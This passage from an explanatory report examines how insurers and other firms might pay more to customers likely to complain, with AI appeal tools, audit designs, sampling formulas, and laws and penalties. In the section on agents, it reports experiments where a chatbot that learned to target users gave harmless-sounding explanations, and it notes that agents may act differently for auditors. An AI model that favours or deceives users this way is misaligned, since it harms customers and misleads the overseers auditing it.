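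The evidence that AI has added to insurers' complaint workload is mostly indirect. In Australia, complaints to the ombudsman about denied claims rose by 32 percent in 2025, to 6,362, according to Insurance Business' *AFCA complaints hit record high in 2025*. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system* quotes the ombudsman as saying that people increasingly use AI both to deal with financial firms and to lodge complaints. In Britain, Credit Connect's *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m* (2026) reports that complaints to firms about insurance and related products rose by 10.1 percent to 790,329 in the second half of 2025, while those about banking and credit cards fell. If chatbots were the main cause, complaints to banks should probably have risen too. By February 2026, British firms had told the ombudsman that long AI-written complaints were slowing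 their replies but not yet causing serious operational trouble.

### The arms race over health coverage

In the United States, health insurers and the hospitals and doctors who bill them have both adopted AI. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026), Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues summarize their January 2026 Health Affairs article on what they call an arms race. In a 2024 survey of 93 large insurers, 37 percent said they used AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims. Hospitals and doctors use it to gather medical records, fill in forms, draft appeals and predict which denials an insurer is most likely to reverse.

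Insurers approve most coverage requests, and Mello and colleagues say AI could approve the obvious ones at once. Easier appeals could also discourage wrongful denials, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. But Mello and colleagues warn that cheaper reviews could make it easier to deny care, and that there is little evidence on how well the tools work.

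One of their concerns is that a tool that predicts which appeals will succeed learns from the insurer's past decisions. Suppose an insurer reverses 90 percent of appealed denials for one treatment and 10 percent for another, although the denials are equally wrong. The tool will recommend that hospitals appeal denials for the first treatment but not the second. The insurer then faces fewer appeals over the second treatment and has a reason to keep rejecting them.

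An insurer could use a similar tool to predict which denials a hospital will appeal. Mello and colleagues note that some new vendors sell to both insurers and providers. These products are meant to standardize data exchange, and using them to predict appeals is only a possibility.

Easier appeals may also discourage denials less than one would hope. In the earlier example, Ruth's insurer saves $12,000 by sending her home instead of to a nursing facility, and an appeal costs it $500. If 17 percent of such patients appeal and win, each denial saves the insurer about $9,900 on average. If AI raised that to 60 percent, many more patients would get their care, but each denial would still save the insurer about $4,500. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) argues more broadly that both sides can profit from escalating while the total cost of the system rises.

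### When more people can contest

Chatbots have made some customers more likely to contest, but no study has measured by how much, so what follows is extrapolation. We return to the example of the thousand claims, with a threshold of 60 percent, and assume that an AI agent raises its owner's chance of contesting from 5 to 80 percent. The hundred likely complainers always get their $1,000. The outcome for the other 900 customers depends on how many of them get AI help and whether the firm can tell who has it.

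| The 900 quiet claimants | Cheapest policy for the firm | Average cost per claim | People who end up underpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has help | Low offer to all 900 | $752.50 | 855 |
| Everyone's chance rises to 30% | Low offer to all 900 | $865 | 630 |
| Everyone's chance rises to 65% | Pay everyone in full | $1,000 | 0 |
| 300 have agents, and the firm can tell who | Low offer to the other 600 | $835 | 570 |
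| 300 have agents, and the firm can't tell who | Low offer to all 900 | $865 | 630 |
| 700 have agents, and the firm can tell who | Low offer to the other 200 | $945 | 190 |
| 700 have agents, and the firm can't tell who | Pay everyone in full | $1,000 | 0 |

A moderate rise in contesting helps the people who contest but doesn't change the offers. When the average chance of contesting is 30 percent, the firm still sends all 900 people the low offer. Once that chance passes 60 percent, the firm pays everyone properly, including those who would never have contested.

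If 700 customers have agents and 200 don't, and the firm can't tell which are which, the 200 get full offers too. Arbel and Shapira think nudniks used to protect other customers in this way, and here software does it instead of unusual people. The 200 lose that protection if the firm can identify the agents, which it might do from the style of their messages or because they disclose that they are agents. The Financial Ombudsman Service has already asked for rules on disputes in which a consumer's agent deals directly with a firm's chatbot.

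Firms can respond by making contests cheaper to handle. If a firm's own AI cut the cost of a contest from $200 to $20, the threshold would rise from 60 to 94 percent. If customers also won only 60 percent of their contests, the low offer would cost an average of $900 per customer even if every customer contested it, and would still be cheaper. Long submissions full of invented case law raise the cost of handling contests because somebody has to check them.

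The firm might also reduce its offers. If agents objected to 65 percent of underpayments regardless of size, an offer of $400 would cost the firm $920 on average, which is less than paying in full. Real agents would probably catch large underpayments more often than small ones, so lower offers may not work for long.

Much therefore depends on who gets help. *Generative complaints* expects younger and more technically confident people to use AI first, but notes that American experience suggests it may be especially useful to people who are less proficient in English. People also have to suspect a problem before they ask a chatbot for a letter. The homeowner who accepted $11,000 never suspected one, so only an agent that checked the offer without being asked would have helped her.

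## How an auditor or regulator could detect it

Regulators often look for mistreatment by counting complaints and checking how many contested decisions firms reverse. A firm that predicts well which customers will contest can improve both figures while leaving most of its customers no better off. In the example of a thousand claims, targeting cut contests by 64 percent but customers' losses by only about 2 percent.

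The overturn rate can be just as misleading. If an insurer predicts which patients would win an appeal and approves their requests at the start, it has no reversals to report, but the patients who wouldn't have appealed are no better off. A high rate is also hard to interpret, because it covers only the denials that people appealed, which were 18 percent of denials in the inspector general's review.

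An auditor therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on customers objecting.

### Re-deciding uncontested cases

The most direct approach is to take decisions that nobody challenged and check whether they were right. The auditor needs the case files and a contest score for each customer. If the firm has no score, or won't share it, the auditor can build one from the firm's past complaints and appeals. The auditor then:

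1. sorts the decisions into bands by contest score;
2. draws a random sample of uncontested cases from each band;
3. has qualified people decide each case again, without seeing the score or the firm's decision;
4. compares the share of wrong decisions in each band.

The number of files depends on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in two bands, the auditor needs about this many files from each:

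n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent if the bands don't differ. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. To tell a 12 percent error rate among quiet customers from 6 percent among likely complainers, the auditor needs n = 7.84 × 0.162 / 0.0036, or about 353 files per band. At an hour per file, one reviewer could finish both bands in about four months.

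Smaller gaps need far larger samples, and telling 12 percent from 10 percent would require about 3,800 files per band. Reviewers' mistakes also increase the number of files needed. If reviewers missed a fifth of the real errors and wrongly faulted 5 percent of the correct decisions, error rates of 12 and 6 percent would appear as 14 and 9.5 percent, and the auditor would need about 800 files per band.

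The comparison can also produce a false accusation. Here a firm ignores contest scores altogether and gets 12 percent of its first decisions wrong in both bands. Only people with a wrong decision contest it, and they always win:

| | Likely to contest | Unlikely to contest |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong decisions that people contest | 72 | 6 |
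| Wrong decisions left uncontested | 48 of 928 | 114 of 994 |
| Uncontested error rate | 5.2% | 11.5% |

The uncontested error rate is twice as high for quiet customers only because likely complainers have already had most of the errors in their cases corrected. To compare the firm's first decisions fairly, the auditor should also re-decide a sample of contested cases, check the firm's first decision in each, and combine the two samples in proportion to the number of contested and uncontested cases in each band. Both bands would then have an error rate of 12 percent. The auditor should still report the uncontested error rate, because it shows how many people have a wrong decision that was never corrected.

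If a gap remains in the first decisions, people who are unlikely to contest are getting worse decisions. This doesn't prove that the firm used a score. These customers might, for example, send in less complete paperwork, so the auditor should compare cases of similar type and complexity.

In two earlier reviews, law students rechecked default judgments in Los Angeles, and the inspector general's office rechecked a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019. Both reviews measured overall error rates, but neither broke them down by how likely each person was to contest.

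A firm could defeat this kind of audit by controlling what goes into the files. If an adjuster photographs only half the damage to a quiet customer's roof, $11,000 will look fair to anyone who reads the file. The auditor would have to send an inspector to some of the roofs to catch this. A firm could also keep every offer within a reasonable range but give likely complainers the top of it. No single decision would be wrong, but the auditor could detect the pattern by comparing the amounts offered to each band. If offers typically vary by 10 percentage points around an independent estimate, about 175 files per band would be enough to detect an average difference of 3 points.

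### Sending matched test customers

An auditor without access to a firm's files can use testers who pose as customers. For example, two testers each report a missing $80 parcel to a shop, but one of them mentions having taken an earlier dispute to the ombudsman. The auditor decides at random which tester says this, repeats the test many times with different accounts, and compares the refunds and how long they took.

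If the tester who mentions the ombudsman consistently gets more, the remark caused the difference, because nothing else varied. This is better evidence of cause than re-deciding files. But the test shows only how the firm responds to signs that appear during the conversation. It can't show what the firm does with ten years of complaint records, because a new account has no history. It also doesn't show what the firm owed, since the firm may have underpaid both testers.

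Refunds and price quotes are fairly easy to test this way. Insurance claims are much harder, because a tester can't produce a real loss, such as hail damage, on demand, and a made-up claim looks like fraud. A regulator would probably have to get the insurer's cooperation or insert test claims into the insurer's system.

Such tests are much easier to run on AI agents. Given a copy of an insurer's agent, an auditor could have simulated customers make the same roof claim thousands of times, changing one reply or one entry in the account history. Repetition is needed because an agent's decisions vary by chance, as they did in Priest's study. If an agent made the full offer to 50 percent of assertive customers and 45 percent of apologetic ones, the auditor would need about 1,560 conversations of each kind to detect the difference. Software could run these with little work, while human testers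 would need months of phone calls.

That study is the closest example, but it varied people's writing style instead of their readiness to contest, and it tested AI systems set up for the research rather than one that a firm was using. The email experiment with American hotels tested real businesses, but the hotels had no money at stake.

A firm could defeat the test by recognizing the testers, perhaps because their accounts are new, and treating them all well. It could also give the auditor a different agent from the one its customers use. Even the same model may act differently with other instructions or tools. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers, made a similar point to American regulators in August 2026, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Imsirovic cited tests in which AI models did 59 percent better on simulated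 cyberattacks with a larger computing budget and no retraining, and warned that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. An auditor should therefore replay some real customer conversations through the agent it was given and check that the agent makes the same offers those customers got.

### Requesting the model and recomputing its decisions

A regulator with the power to demand documents can ask what a model predicts and how the firm uses the prediction. The request should cover the model's inputs, the label it was trained on, the objective it serves, the rules that turn its output into an offer, and a log of every change.

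The label, meaning the outcome the model is trained to predict, may be the most revealing item. A model trained on whether past claimants hired a lawyer produces a contest score, even if the firm calls it a "complexity index". An objective that counts the cost of complaints but not the cost to customers of being underpaid can lead the model to favour likely complainers. The log should record when the firm added an input such as past complaints, who approved it and what savings they expected.

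ASIC's Australian case over loyalty discounts shows why the log is necessary. ASIC alleges that the insurers used three successive demand models between August 2017 and January 2023. At times, the inputs included the amount of the loyalty discount the customer already received. An auditor who recalculated a 2019 premium with the 2022 model could get the wrong answer. ASIC also alleges that the insurers never knew how such inputs affected individual premiums. If so, a regulator would have to run the model to find out.

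An auditor can test whether the contest score affected decisions by removing it and recalculating each one. If the decisions change, the score affected them, but the size of the effect depends on what replaces the score. In the example of a thousand claims, the firm pays the full $1,000 to the hundred people with more than a 60 percent chance of contesting, and $700 to everyone else. The average chance is 12.5 percent. If the auditor gives everyone the average, everyone is offered $700, and the score appears to have given a hundred people a $300 bonus. If the auditor gives everyone an 80 percent chance, everyone is offered $1,000, and the score appears to have cost nine hundred people $300 each. To find out which description is right, the auditor has to re-decide a sample of the claims and establish what the firm owed.

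An auditor's recalculation can also miss the practice if the firm's model relies on proxies. A firm could delete its contest score and train a new model to predict what similar claimants settled for. If adjusters used to pay more to people who phoned twice, the new model may also produce higher offers for them, even if neither its inputs nor its label includes complaints or lawsuits. To detect this, the auditor would need to build a separate contest score and test whether offers still rise with it among customers who are owed the same amount.

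### Comparing figures that firms must report

British insurers have to send data on how their products perform to the FCA, which publishes much of it by firm. The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* covers products with more than £400,000 in retail premiums and more than 3,000 policies. It includes how often customers claim, the share of claims accepted, the average payout and complaints as a share of claims.

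An auditor can look for firms whose figures stand out from those of others selling the same product, and then ask why. In 2025, insurers accepted 62 to 71 percent of home insurance claims, depending on the type of cover, compared with 83 to 86 percent for travel and 99 percent for motor. Complaints came to 7 to 13 percent of home claims, and at most 6 percent of claims for most other products.

This approach has worked when a product pays out little to everyone. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers the gap between what a car cost and what the motor insurer pays if the car is written off. In 2022, only 7 percent of GAP premiums was paid out in claims. The FCA used this data when deciding to act, and firms agreed to pause sales until they could show that the product was fair value.

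The figures are much less useful for finding unequal treatment within a firm. Suppose two insurers each receive 1,000 valid claims, 100 of them from likely complainers. One insurer accepts 90 percent of claims in both groups. The other accepts all 100 claims from likely complainers and 800 of the remaining 900. Both report an acceptance rate of 90 percent, but the second will probably report fewer complaints and so look like the better insurer.

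Underpaid claims also count as accepted. Motor insurance's 99 percent acceptance rate does not reveal the low opening offers on written-off cars that the FCA found by examining firms' claims handling. Which?'s *Home and travel claims* reports acceptance rates above 90 percent for most of the 34 types of insurance in the data, so for many products the rates are of little use for telling firms apart.

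Firms also count claims differently. Insurance Times quotes Lloyds Banking Group as saying its figures include customer enquiries that other firms leave out, which would lower its acceptance rate. The FCA says the home insurance rates should be treated with caution for this reason. It contacted 35 firms about possible errors before publishing the 2025 data, and around half sent corrected figures. It planned to publish a review of the reporting rules later in 2026.

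Insurers could also report their average first offer and average final payment separately for customers who objected and customers who didn't. This would reveal firms that pay more only after an objection. A firm that predicted objections accurately could still go undetected, because it would make higher first offers to the customers it expected to object. To detect this, the regulator would need results broken down by contest score, preferably one it had calculated itself.

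### Legal privilege and vendors' secrets

A regulator may find that the firm has already analyzed the problem but can keep the result out of court. In May 2022, ASIC demanded that Insurance Australia Group hand over any reports on how far its demand factors, its "renewal optimiser" or customers' propensity to pay affected premiums and loyalty discounts. The company identified a technical paper from June 2020 as one such report but said it was privileged, or legally protected as a confidential communication made to obtain legal advice.

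The paper's main author was Wei Lin, an actuary on loan from a consultancy. The company had set up a pricing taskforce in 2019, after consultants noticed possible problems with how it applied discounts. Lin worked in a secure room, marked each draft "confidential and privileged", and had instructions not to write on whiteboards where others could see. ASIC received the paper under a confidential disclosure agreement signed in August 2022. ASIC could read the paper but could not use it as evidence unless a court ruled that it was not privileged.

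ASIC argued that legal advice was not the paper's dominant purpose, because the paper also served the pricing and compliance teams. In February 2026, Justice Rofe of the Federal Court of Australia read the paper and ruled for the insurers. The company's lawyers needed an actuary to explain the pricing before they could advise whether it broke the law, and Rofe found that the other teams' involvement supported that work. But Rofe refused to look at further privileged documents that the insurers wanted to show the court but not ASIC, because ASIC could not have tested them.

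The disclosure agreement didn't help ASIC either. *ASIC v Macleod*, by Ellis, Tay and colleagues, describes a 2024 appeal judgment in a different case, which held that handing over documents under such an agreement does not waive privilege. The rule encourages firms to show regulators documents they would otherwise withhold, but a regulator can then know what a report contains and be unable to prove it in court.

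The ruling may encourage firms to involve lawyers before they examine a pricing model, but that won't always make the findings privileged. A month later, in *Medibank Private Limited v McClure*, Wigney, Lee and Hespe (2026) refused the health insurer Medibank permission to appeal against a decision that outside reports on a cyberattack were not privileged. There is also a case for protecting such investigations. By June 2022, Insurance Australia Group expected to refund A$380 million on about four million policies through its wider pricing review, and it might have searched less thoroughly if ASIC could have used every finding in court.

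The February ruling concerned a report about the pricing, not the pricing model or the premiums. A regulator that obtains the model and premiums can repeat the analysis with its own actuaries, though this takes time and expertise.

When a vendor supplies the score, the insurer may not know enough to answer the regulator's questions. Imsirovic told the American regulators that insurers can find it much harder to get a vendor to agree to testing rights or notice of important updates than to set controls on their own systems. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a planned registry of outside companies that supply data and models to insurers. Regulators could use it to find out whom to ask, but it is not designed as a licensing system, and insurers would still be responsible for checking their vendors. A regulator could also reject a vendor's secrecy as an excuse and treat a score the insurer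 can't explain as one it shouldn't use.

### Agents whose policy nobody wrote down

Document requests work poorly when an AI agent has learned from its rewards which customers to favour, because there may be no contest score or written rule. Asking the agent to explain its offers may not help either, since in experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot that learned to target users nearly always gave harmless-sounding reasons.

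The auditor can still examine what the agent does by re-deciding cases, which works as well for an agent's offers as for a human adjuster's, and by using simulated customers to find which signs change its behaviour. The auditor should also ask whether the agent's training rewarded low payouts and few complaints, even if the insurer's written policy requires equal treatment.

These checks would require the insurer to keep each conversation, the version and instructions of the agent that handled it, and anything the agent remembered about the customer from earlier contacts. Imsirovic recommended that insurers log an agent's actions in enough detail to reconstruct them. Imsirovic also said that most of the agents insurers had deployed so far were in lower-stakes roles, such as answering common questions. Insurers therefore still have time to set up the logs before agents start settling many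 claims.

### What regulators' current reviews would find

American state regulators can ask NAIC staff to review the statistical models behind property and casualty insurance rates. The draft manual for these reviews, NAIC (2025), gives priority to the twenty largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states. The staff examine the documentation and write a technical report, which regulators in participating states can share through a database.

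Such a review could well reveal that an insurer used past complaints to set a premium. But it covers rates, not settlement offers. The staff don't recommend whether a state should accept a model, and they don't test whether its results disadvantage a protected group. The draft's checklist of required documents covers only generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, although the NAIC planned to add others. The reports are confidential, so customers and researchers can't check them.

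A newer questionnaire, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, also covers claims and customer service. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026, and the NAIC planned to consider a final version at its autumn meeting. In the first part of the late-August draft, insurers report how many AI systems they use in each area of the business, how many models directly affect consumers, and what the models are for. A litigation score used to assign claims to adjusters would belong in the claims row. The insurer might describe its purpose as "claims triage", which would be accurate, but the regulator could not tell from that description that the score predicts lawsuits.

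Regulators can also request an inventory that describes each model, its effect on consumers and how risky the insurer considers it. Later parts cover governance, high-risk models and data. In the narrative version of the governance questions, regulators ask how the insurer finds and resolves errors, but not whether any model predicts complaints or appeals. An insurer could truthfully answer that it finds errors through complaints.

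Past complaints or lawsuits used as inputs seem most likely to show up in the part on data. In NAIC's *Combined Comments* on an earlier draft, an industry group asked for that part to be deleted because it found it too burdensome and thought some of the data requested was unclear or very broad. Regulators can also stop after the first part if an insurer's answers suggest little risk. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators are also interested in training data and change histories, which would help an auditor recalculate decisions.

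In Europe, EIOPA's expert group recommended in 2021 that insurers keep records of why they use an AI system, what data they trained it on and how they built it, with fuller records for systems that affect customers more. An auditor with those records could identify a contest score from its label and inputs. But a stated purpose such as "reduce litigation costs" could describe either an insurer that pays every valid claim promptly or one that pays only the likely litigants in full. To distinguish them, the auditor would need to reassess some uncontested claims.

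## Rules that forbid the practice or remove its profit

An auditor who finds that a firm pays likely complainers more can do little about it unless the firm has broken a rule. Hardly any rules mention predicting complaints, so whether the law covers a contest score depends mostly on what the firm uses it for.

### Rules on prices and payouts

American law is clearest about insurance premiums. Under the standard in the NAIC's white paper, an insurer may not charge someone less because they tend to complain. But the standard covers rates, so it doesn't stop an insurer from charging two homeowners the same premium and then offering to settle one's roof claim for $14,000 and the other's for $11,000.

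State laws on unfair claims practices apply instead. Many follow an NAIC model that requires insurers to try in good faith to settle promptly and fairly once their liability is reasonably clear. A regulator generally has to show that the insurer broke the rule flagrantly, or often enough to suggest a general business practice. If the insurer owes $14,000, an offer of $11,000 is unfair whether or not the insurer used a score to set it. But if any amount from $11,000 to $14,000 is reasonable, the insurer can probably use the score to decide who gets $14,000.

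Policyholders in many states can also sue an insurer for *bad faith* and may win more than the claim was worth, including punitive damages. Most states don't extend this right to third-party claimants such as Carol.

In one bad-faith case, a judge found conduct very close to the practice. State Farm refused to settle claims against Curtis Campbell, a Utah driver it insured, and the trial ended in a judgment against him for more than his policy covered. State Farm then told Campbell and his wife to put a for-sale sign on their house. They sued, and presented evidence that the company had capped payouts for two decades and rewarded adjusters who paid less than claims were worth. According to the Utah Supreme Court, the trial judge found that State Farm consistently aimed its fraudulent practices at poor minorities, women and elderly people, who it believed "would be less likely to object or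 take legal action". State Farm based this prediction on crude assumptions about groups rather than a score for each customer.

State Farm argued that there was no evidence of wider fraud, because this was the only bad-faith action against it in fifteen years. But if the company targeted people who were unlikely to sue, the lack of other lawsuits would be weak evidence that it had treated other customers fairly.

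The Utah court upheld $145 million in punitive damages, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003) overturned the award. The justices held that Utah couldn't punish the company for conduct unrelated to the Campbells' loss, and that punitive damages should seldom be much more than nine times the compensation. They didn't reject the finding about whom State Farm targeted. Under these limits, one customer's lawsuit is unlikely to make a firm pay for underpaying thousands of customers who don't complain.

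British rules on payouts are stricter. In December 2022, the regulator, the FCA, stated in *Insurance providers warned not to undervalue cars or other insured items* that insurers may not offer less than fair market value. After a later review of written-off cars, it added that an insurer's first offer should be its best estimate of the car's value. An insurer that follows this can't first offer the lowest value in a range and raise it only for customers who object.

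The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires British financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. The FCA expects insurers to check that customers who don't go to the ombudsman aren't getting systematically worse outcomes than those who do. An insurer that based its offers on how likely each customer was to contest them would be causing the worse outcomes it is supposed to check for. However, the FCA said only that low first offers that are raised when customers challenge them "can be unfair". It used firmer language only for insurers that knowingly offer less than they owe.

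Outside insurance, federal law bans American firms from unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Suppose a shop owes two customers $80 each but pays only the one likely to complain. The other can't easily avoid a loss she doesn't know about, so a regulator would have a good argument that the practice is unfair. That argument would be much weaker if a subscriber paid the advertised price while someone else got half off.

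### Rules on data and automated decisions

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a contest score is personal data, and customers can ask for a copy of theirs. They also have a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for consent and for decisions necessary to a contract. Having an employee approve each offer doesn't necessarily exempt a firm from this rule. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A claims score could be one too if adjusters nearly always follow it.

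A low offer on a damaged house may well be significant enough to count, but a missing $5 discount probably isn't. The right of access also depends on customers asking, and those scored as unlikely to contest are presumably among the least likely to ask.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main American law on consumer reports, gives people access to files that outside agencies compile for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. It generally doesn't cover a firm's records of its own dealings with a customer, so it doesn't cover an insurer's in-house score. It may not cover a purchased score either when an insurer uses it to settle a claim, because the act mentions underwriting insurance but not paying claims. Federal Trade Commission staff have interpreted the act as excluding that use.

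The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it lists as "high-risk". In insurance, the list covers systems for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health cover, as EIOPA (2025) notes. It does not cover motor or home insurance, or claims handling of any kind. An amending law has postponed the duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for systems on this list.

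The act already bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way. An agent that learned to pressure elderly claimants into signing releases might break this rule, but a score used only to lower their offers probably wouldn't.

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (August 2025) covers the insurance systems that the AI Act leaves out of its high-risk list, including claims management. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors and based it on existing insurance law, which requires insurers to act honestly, fairly and in customers' best interests. Under the Opinion, insurers should make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their data, monitor how their systems affect customers, and tell customers who ask how an AI system influenced an important decision. These expectations vary with how much a system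 could affect people.

A supervisor could use the opinion to object to a contest score in claims handling, but would have to argue from general fairness, because EIOPA doesn't mention predicting complaints. The opinion includes examples of record-keeping and fairness measures from the 2021 report by EIOPA's expert group, but not the group's recommendation against basing compensation on what a person would accept. Most of the fairness measures compare groups such as men and women, so an insurer could pass them while underpaying people of both sexes who are unlikely to complain. The exception is "individual fairness", which means treating similar people similarly, but EIOPA's example concerns premiums.

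The opinion also calls for ways to seek redress and says ordinary complaints procedures would normally be enough, but these wouldn't work against a system that picks out people who don't complain. In August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to look at how supervisors are applying the opinion.

EIOPA says insurance law requires proper oversight of mathematical models, whether or not they are called AI. A firm might still argue that a simple contest score isn't AI, because European Commission guidelines, which EIOPA quotes, exclude some systems based on long-established methods such as logistic regression. The oversight requirement would apply to the score anyway.

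### Disclosure laws and bans on personalized prices

Since November 2025, most firms in New York that set a price with an algorithm and a customer's personal data have had to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". They don't have to tell customers whether the algorithm raised or lowered their price. *Section 349-A Pricing* (New York State Senate, 2025) exempts insurers and many financial institutions. It also exempts prices offered to existing subscribers that are lower than the price in their contract, which covers many retention discounts. The attorney general must first order a firm to fix a violation, and can seek up to $1,000 per violation if it doesn't.

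Several US states and cities have banned surveillance pricing. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have enacted bans, that Seattle's was signed in October, and that New York's city council passed one on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. The bans can be narrow. New Jersey's covers groceries and certain household goods, and takes effect on 1 August 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting ‘Surveillance’ Pricing for Groceries* (2026).

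In June 2026, New York State's legislature passed a broader ban, the One Fair Price Act. The governor had not signed it by mid-November. The deadline to act on it is 31 December, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). It too exempts insurers, as well as some credit decisions, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

The table gives a best reading of whether each rule covers a contest score. Courts have tested few of these questions.

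| Rule | Settlement offer | Refund | Retention discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| US insurance rate standards | No | No | Only if it changes an insurance premium |
| US claims-practice and bad-faith law | Yes, if the offer is below what the insurer owes | No | No |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yes | Financial firms only | Financial firms only, and less clearly |
| US ban on unfair practices | Limited, because states regulate insurers | Yes, if the firm owes the refund | Doubtful |
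| GDPR rule on automated decisions | Yes, if automated and significant | Only for large sums | Unlikely |
| US consumer-report law | Probably not | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No | No | No |
| New York disclosure law | No | No | Not if it is below the contract price |
| One Fair Price Act (unsigned) | No | Probably not | Probably, outside insurance |

Legislators have focused far more on what firms charge than on what they pay out. A regulator can compare two prices for the same policy or the same groceries without deciding what either should have been, while a payout rule usually requires someone to establish what the firm owed. This leaves the law weakest on payouts, where customers are also least able to protect themselves. With prices, they can compare offers and often buy elsewhere.

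### Making payment automatic

A regulator can try to make contest scores useless instead of forbidding them. The simplest way is to have firms pay without waiting for a claim. Many British broadband and landline providers, for instance, pay a fixed daily amount when they take more than two working days to repair a complete loss of service. Everyone affected gets the same daily amount, so a score would not change what a customer receives.

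This works best when the firm's own records show the failure and a standard sum is roughly fair. A home insurer could pay a fixed amount whenever a weather station recorded hail above a certain size, but some owners would get more than their roof repairs cost and others less.

Where each case needs judgment, a regulator could require a firm that has to correct one case to correct all similar ones. In the example of a thousand claims, the firm gains $247,500 by paying $300 too little to each of the 900 people who have only a 5 percent chance of contesting. If a single contest forced the firm to repay everyone, it would keep the money only if all 900 stayed quiet, which is practically impossible. Its most profitable choice would be to underpay 18 people, for an expected gain of about $2,000.

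The rule lets one persistent customer protect everyone else, as Arbel and Shapira thought nudniks used to do. It also makes an accurate score more valuable. If the firm could find 900 people who each had only a 0.1 percent chance of contesting, there would be a 41 percent chance that none of them did, and its expected gain would return to about $110,000. Firms could also avoid triggering the rule by quietly raising an offer over the phone. To prevent this, the rule would have to count any increase made without new information as a correction.

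British motor insurers have already had to do something similar for underpaid claims on written-off cars. The FCA's *Over 270,000 motorists receive motor insurance compensation* (2025) reports that they had paid £129 million of an expected £200 million to almost 150,000 people. The announcement mentions repayments but no fines. If a firm only ever has to repay the shortfall, it loses little by underpaying, especially if it might not get caught.

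### How large a penalty an audit needs

Correcting similar cases can't help if nobody ever contests, so the regulator also needs audits. Suppose a firm underpays a customer by *d* dollars and she will never object. An auditor checks a random share *a* of cases and always spots a shortfall. When that happens, the firm repays *d* and also pays a penalty of *m* times *d*. Its expected gain from underpaying her is

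(1 − a)d − a × m × d = d × [1 − a(1 + m)]

Underpaying stops being profitable when a(1 + m) reaches 1, so the penalty has to be at least m = 1/a − 1.

| Share of cases audited | Penalty as a multiple of the shortfall | Penalty on a $300 shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $300 |
| 10% | 9 | $2,700 |
| 2% | 49 | $14,700 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 49,999 | About $15 million |

The last row uses the Utah trial judge's estimate, which State Farm didn't dispute, that the company's conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. An earlier Utah decision had warned that a company able to predict how rarely it would be caught could calculate, as the formula does, whether fraud was worth it.

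If punitive damages can seldom exceed nine times the loss, they remove the profit only when at least a tenth of cases are detected. The Supreme Court has said higher ratios may be allowed when an injury is hard to detect, as this one arguably is. Fines that a legislature sets in advance face different legal tests and can be larger. Utah law allowed $10,000 for each act of fraud. That is 33 times a $300 shortfall, so auditing about 3 percent of cases would be enough. But it is only half of a $20,000 shortfall, so the regulator would have to audit two-thirds of those cases. The regulator would also have to prove fraud, not just a low offer.

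Auditors also make mistakes. If they missed a fifth of the shortfalls in the cases they checked, a 2 percent audit would need a penalty of about 62 times the loss to remove the profit.

A regulator can avoid such extreme penalties by making the firm repay every similar case after a single finding. A 2 percent audit of the 900 quiet claimants would cover 18 files. If the firm had underpaid all 900, every file would show it, and repayment plus any penalty would leave the firm worse off. If it had underpaid a random tenth of them, the audit would still have about an 85 percent chance of finding at least one shortfall. A penalty of about 18 percent of the total shortfall, instead of 49 times the shortfall, would then be enough to remove the expected profit.

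This depends on which cases count as similar. A firm would want to treat each low offer as one adjuster's mistake, so the regulator should be able to extend a finding to everyone whose offer came from the same model or included the same type of deduction.

### The costs of stricter rules

In this example, auditing 20 of the thousand claims would cost $3,000, assuming each file takes an hour at $150 an hour, while the targeted claimants lose $256,500. Sending inspectors to roofs or asking doctors to re-decide coverage denials would cost far more per case, which is another reason to check a small sample and extend the findings to the rest.

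Firms can also object that paying everyone in full would raise prices, which is true if competition currently forces them to pass their savings on. Full payment raises the average cost of a claim from $752.50 to $1,000. If one policyholder in 20 claims each year, that adds about $12 to each annual premium. This doesn't seem a strong reason to keep underpaying claimants, because customers would be paying the extra $12 for cover they thought they already had.

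A more serious worry is that an insurer penalized heavily for paying too little, but not for paying too much, will stop questioning inflated claims. Honest customers would then bear the cost of those claims. Auditors can reduce this risk by accepting any offer that reflects the insurer's best estimate of what the claim is worth, as long as the insurer ignores how likely the customer is to object when making it.

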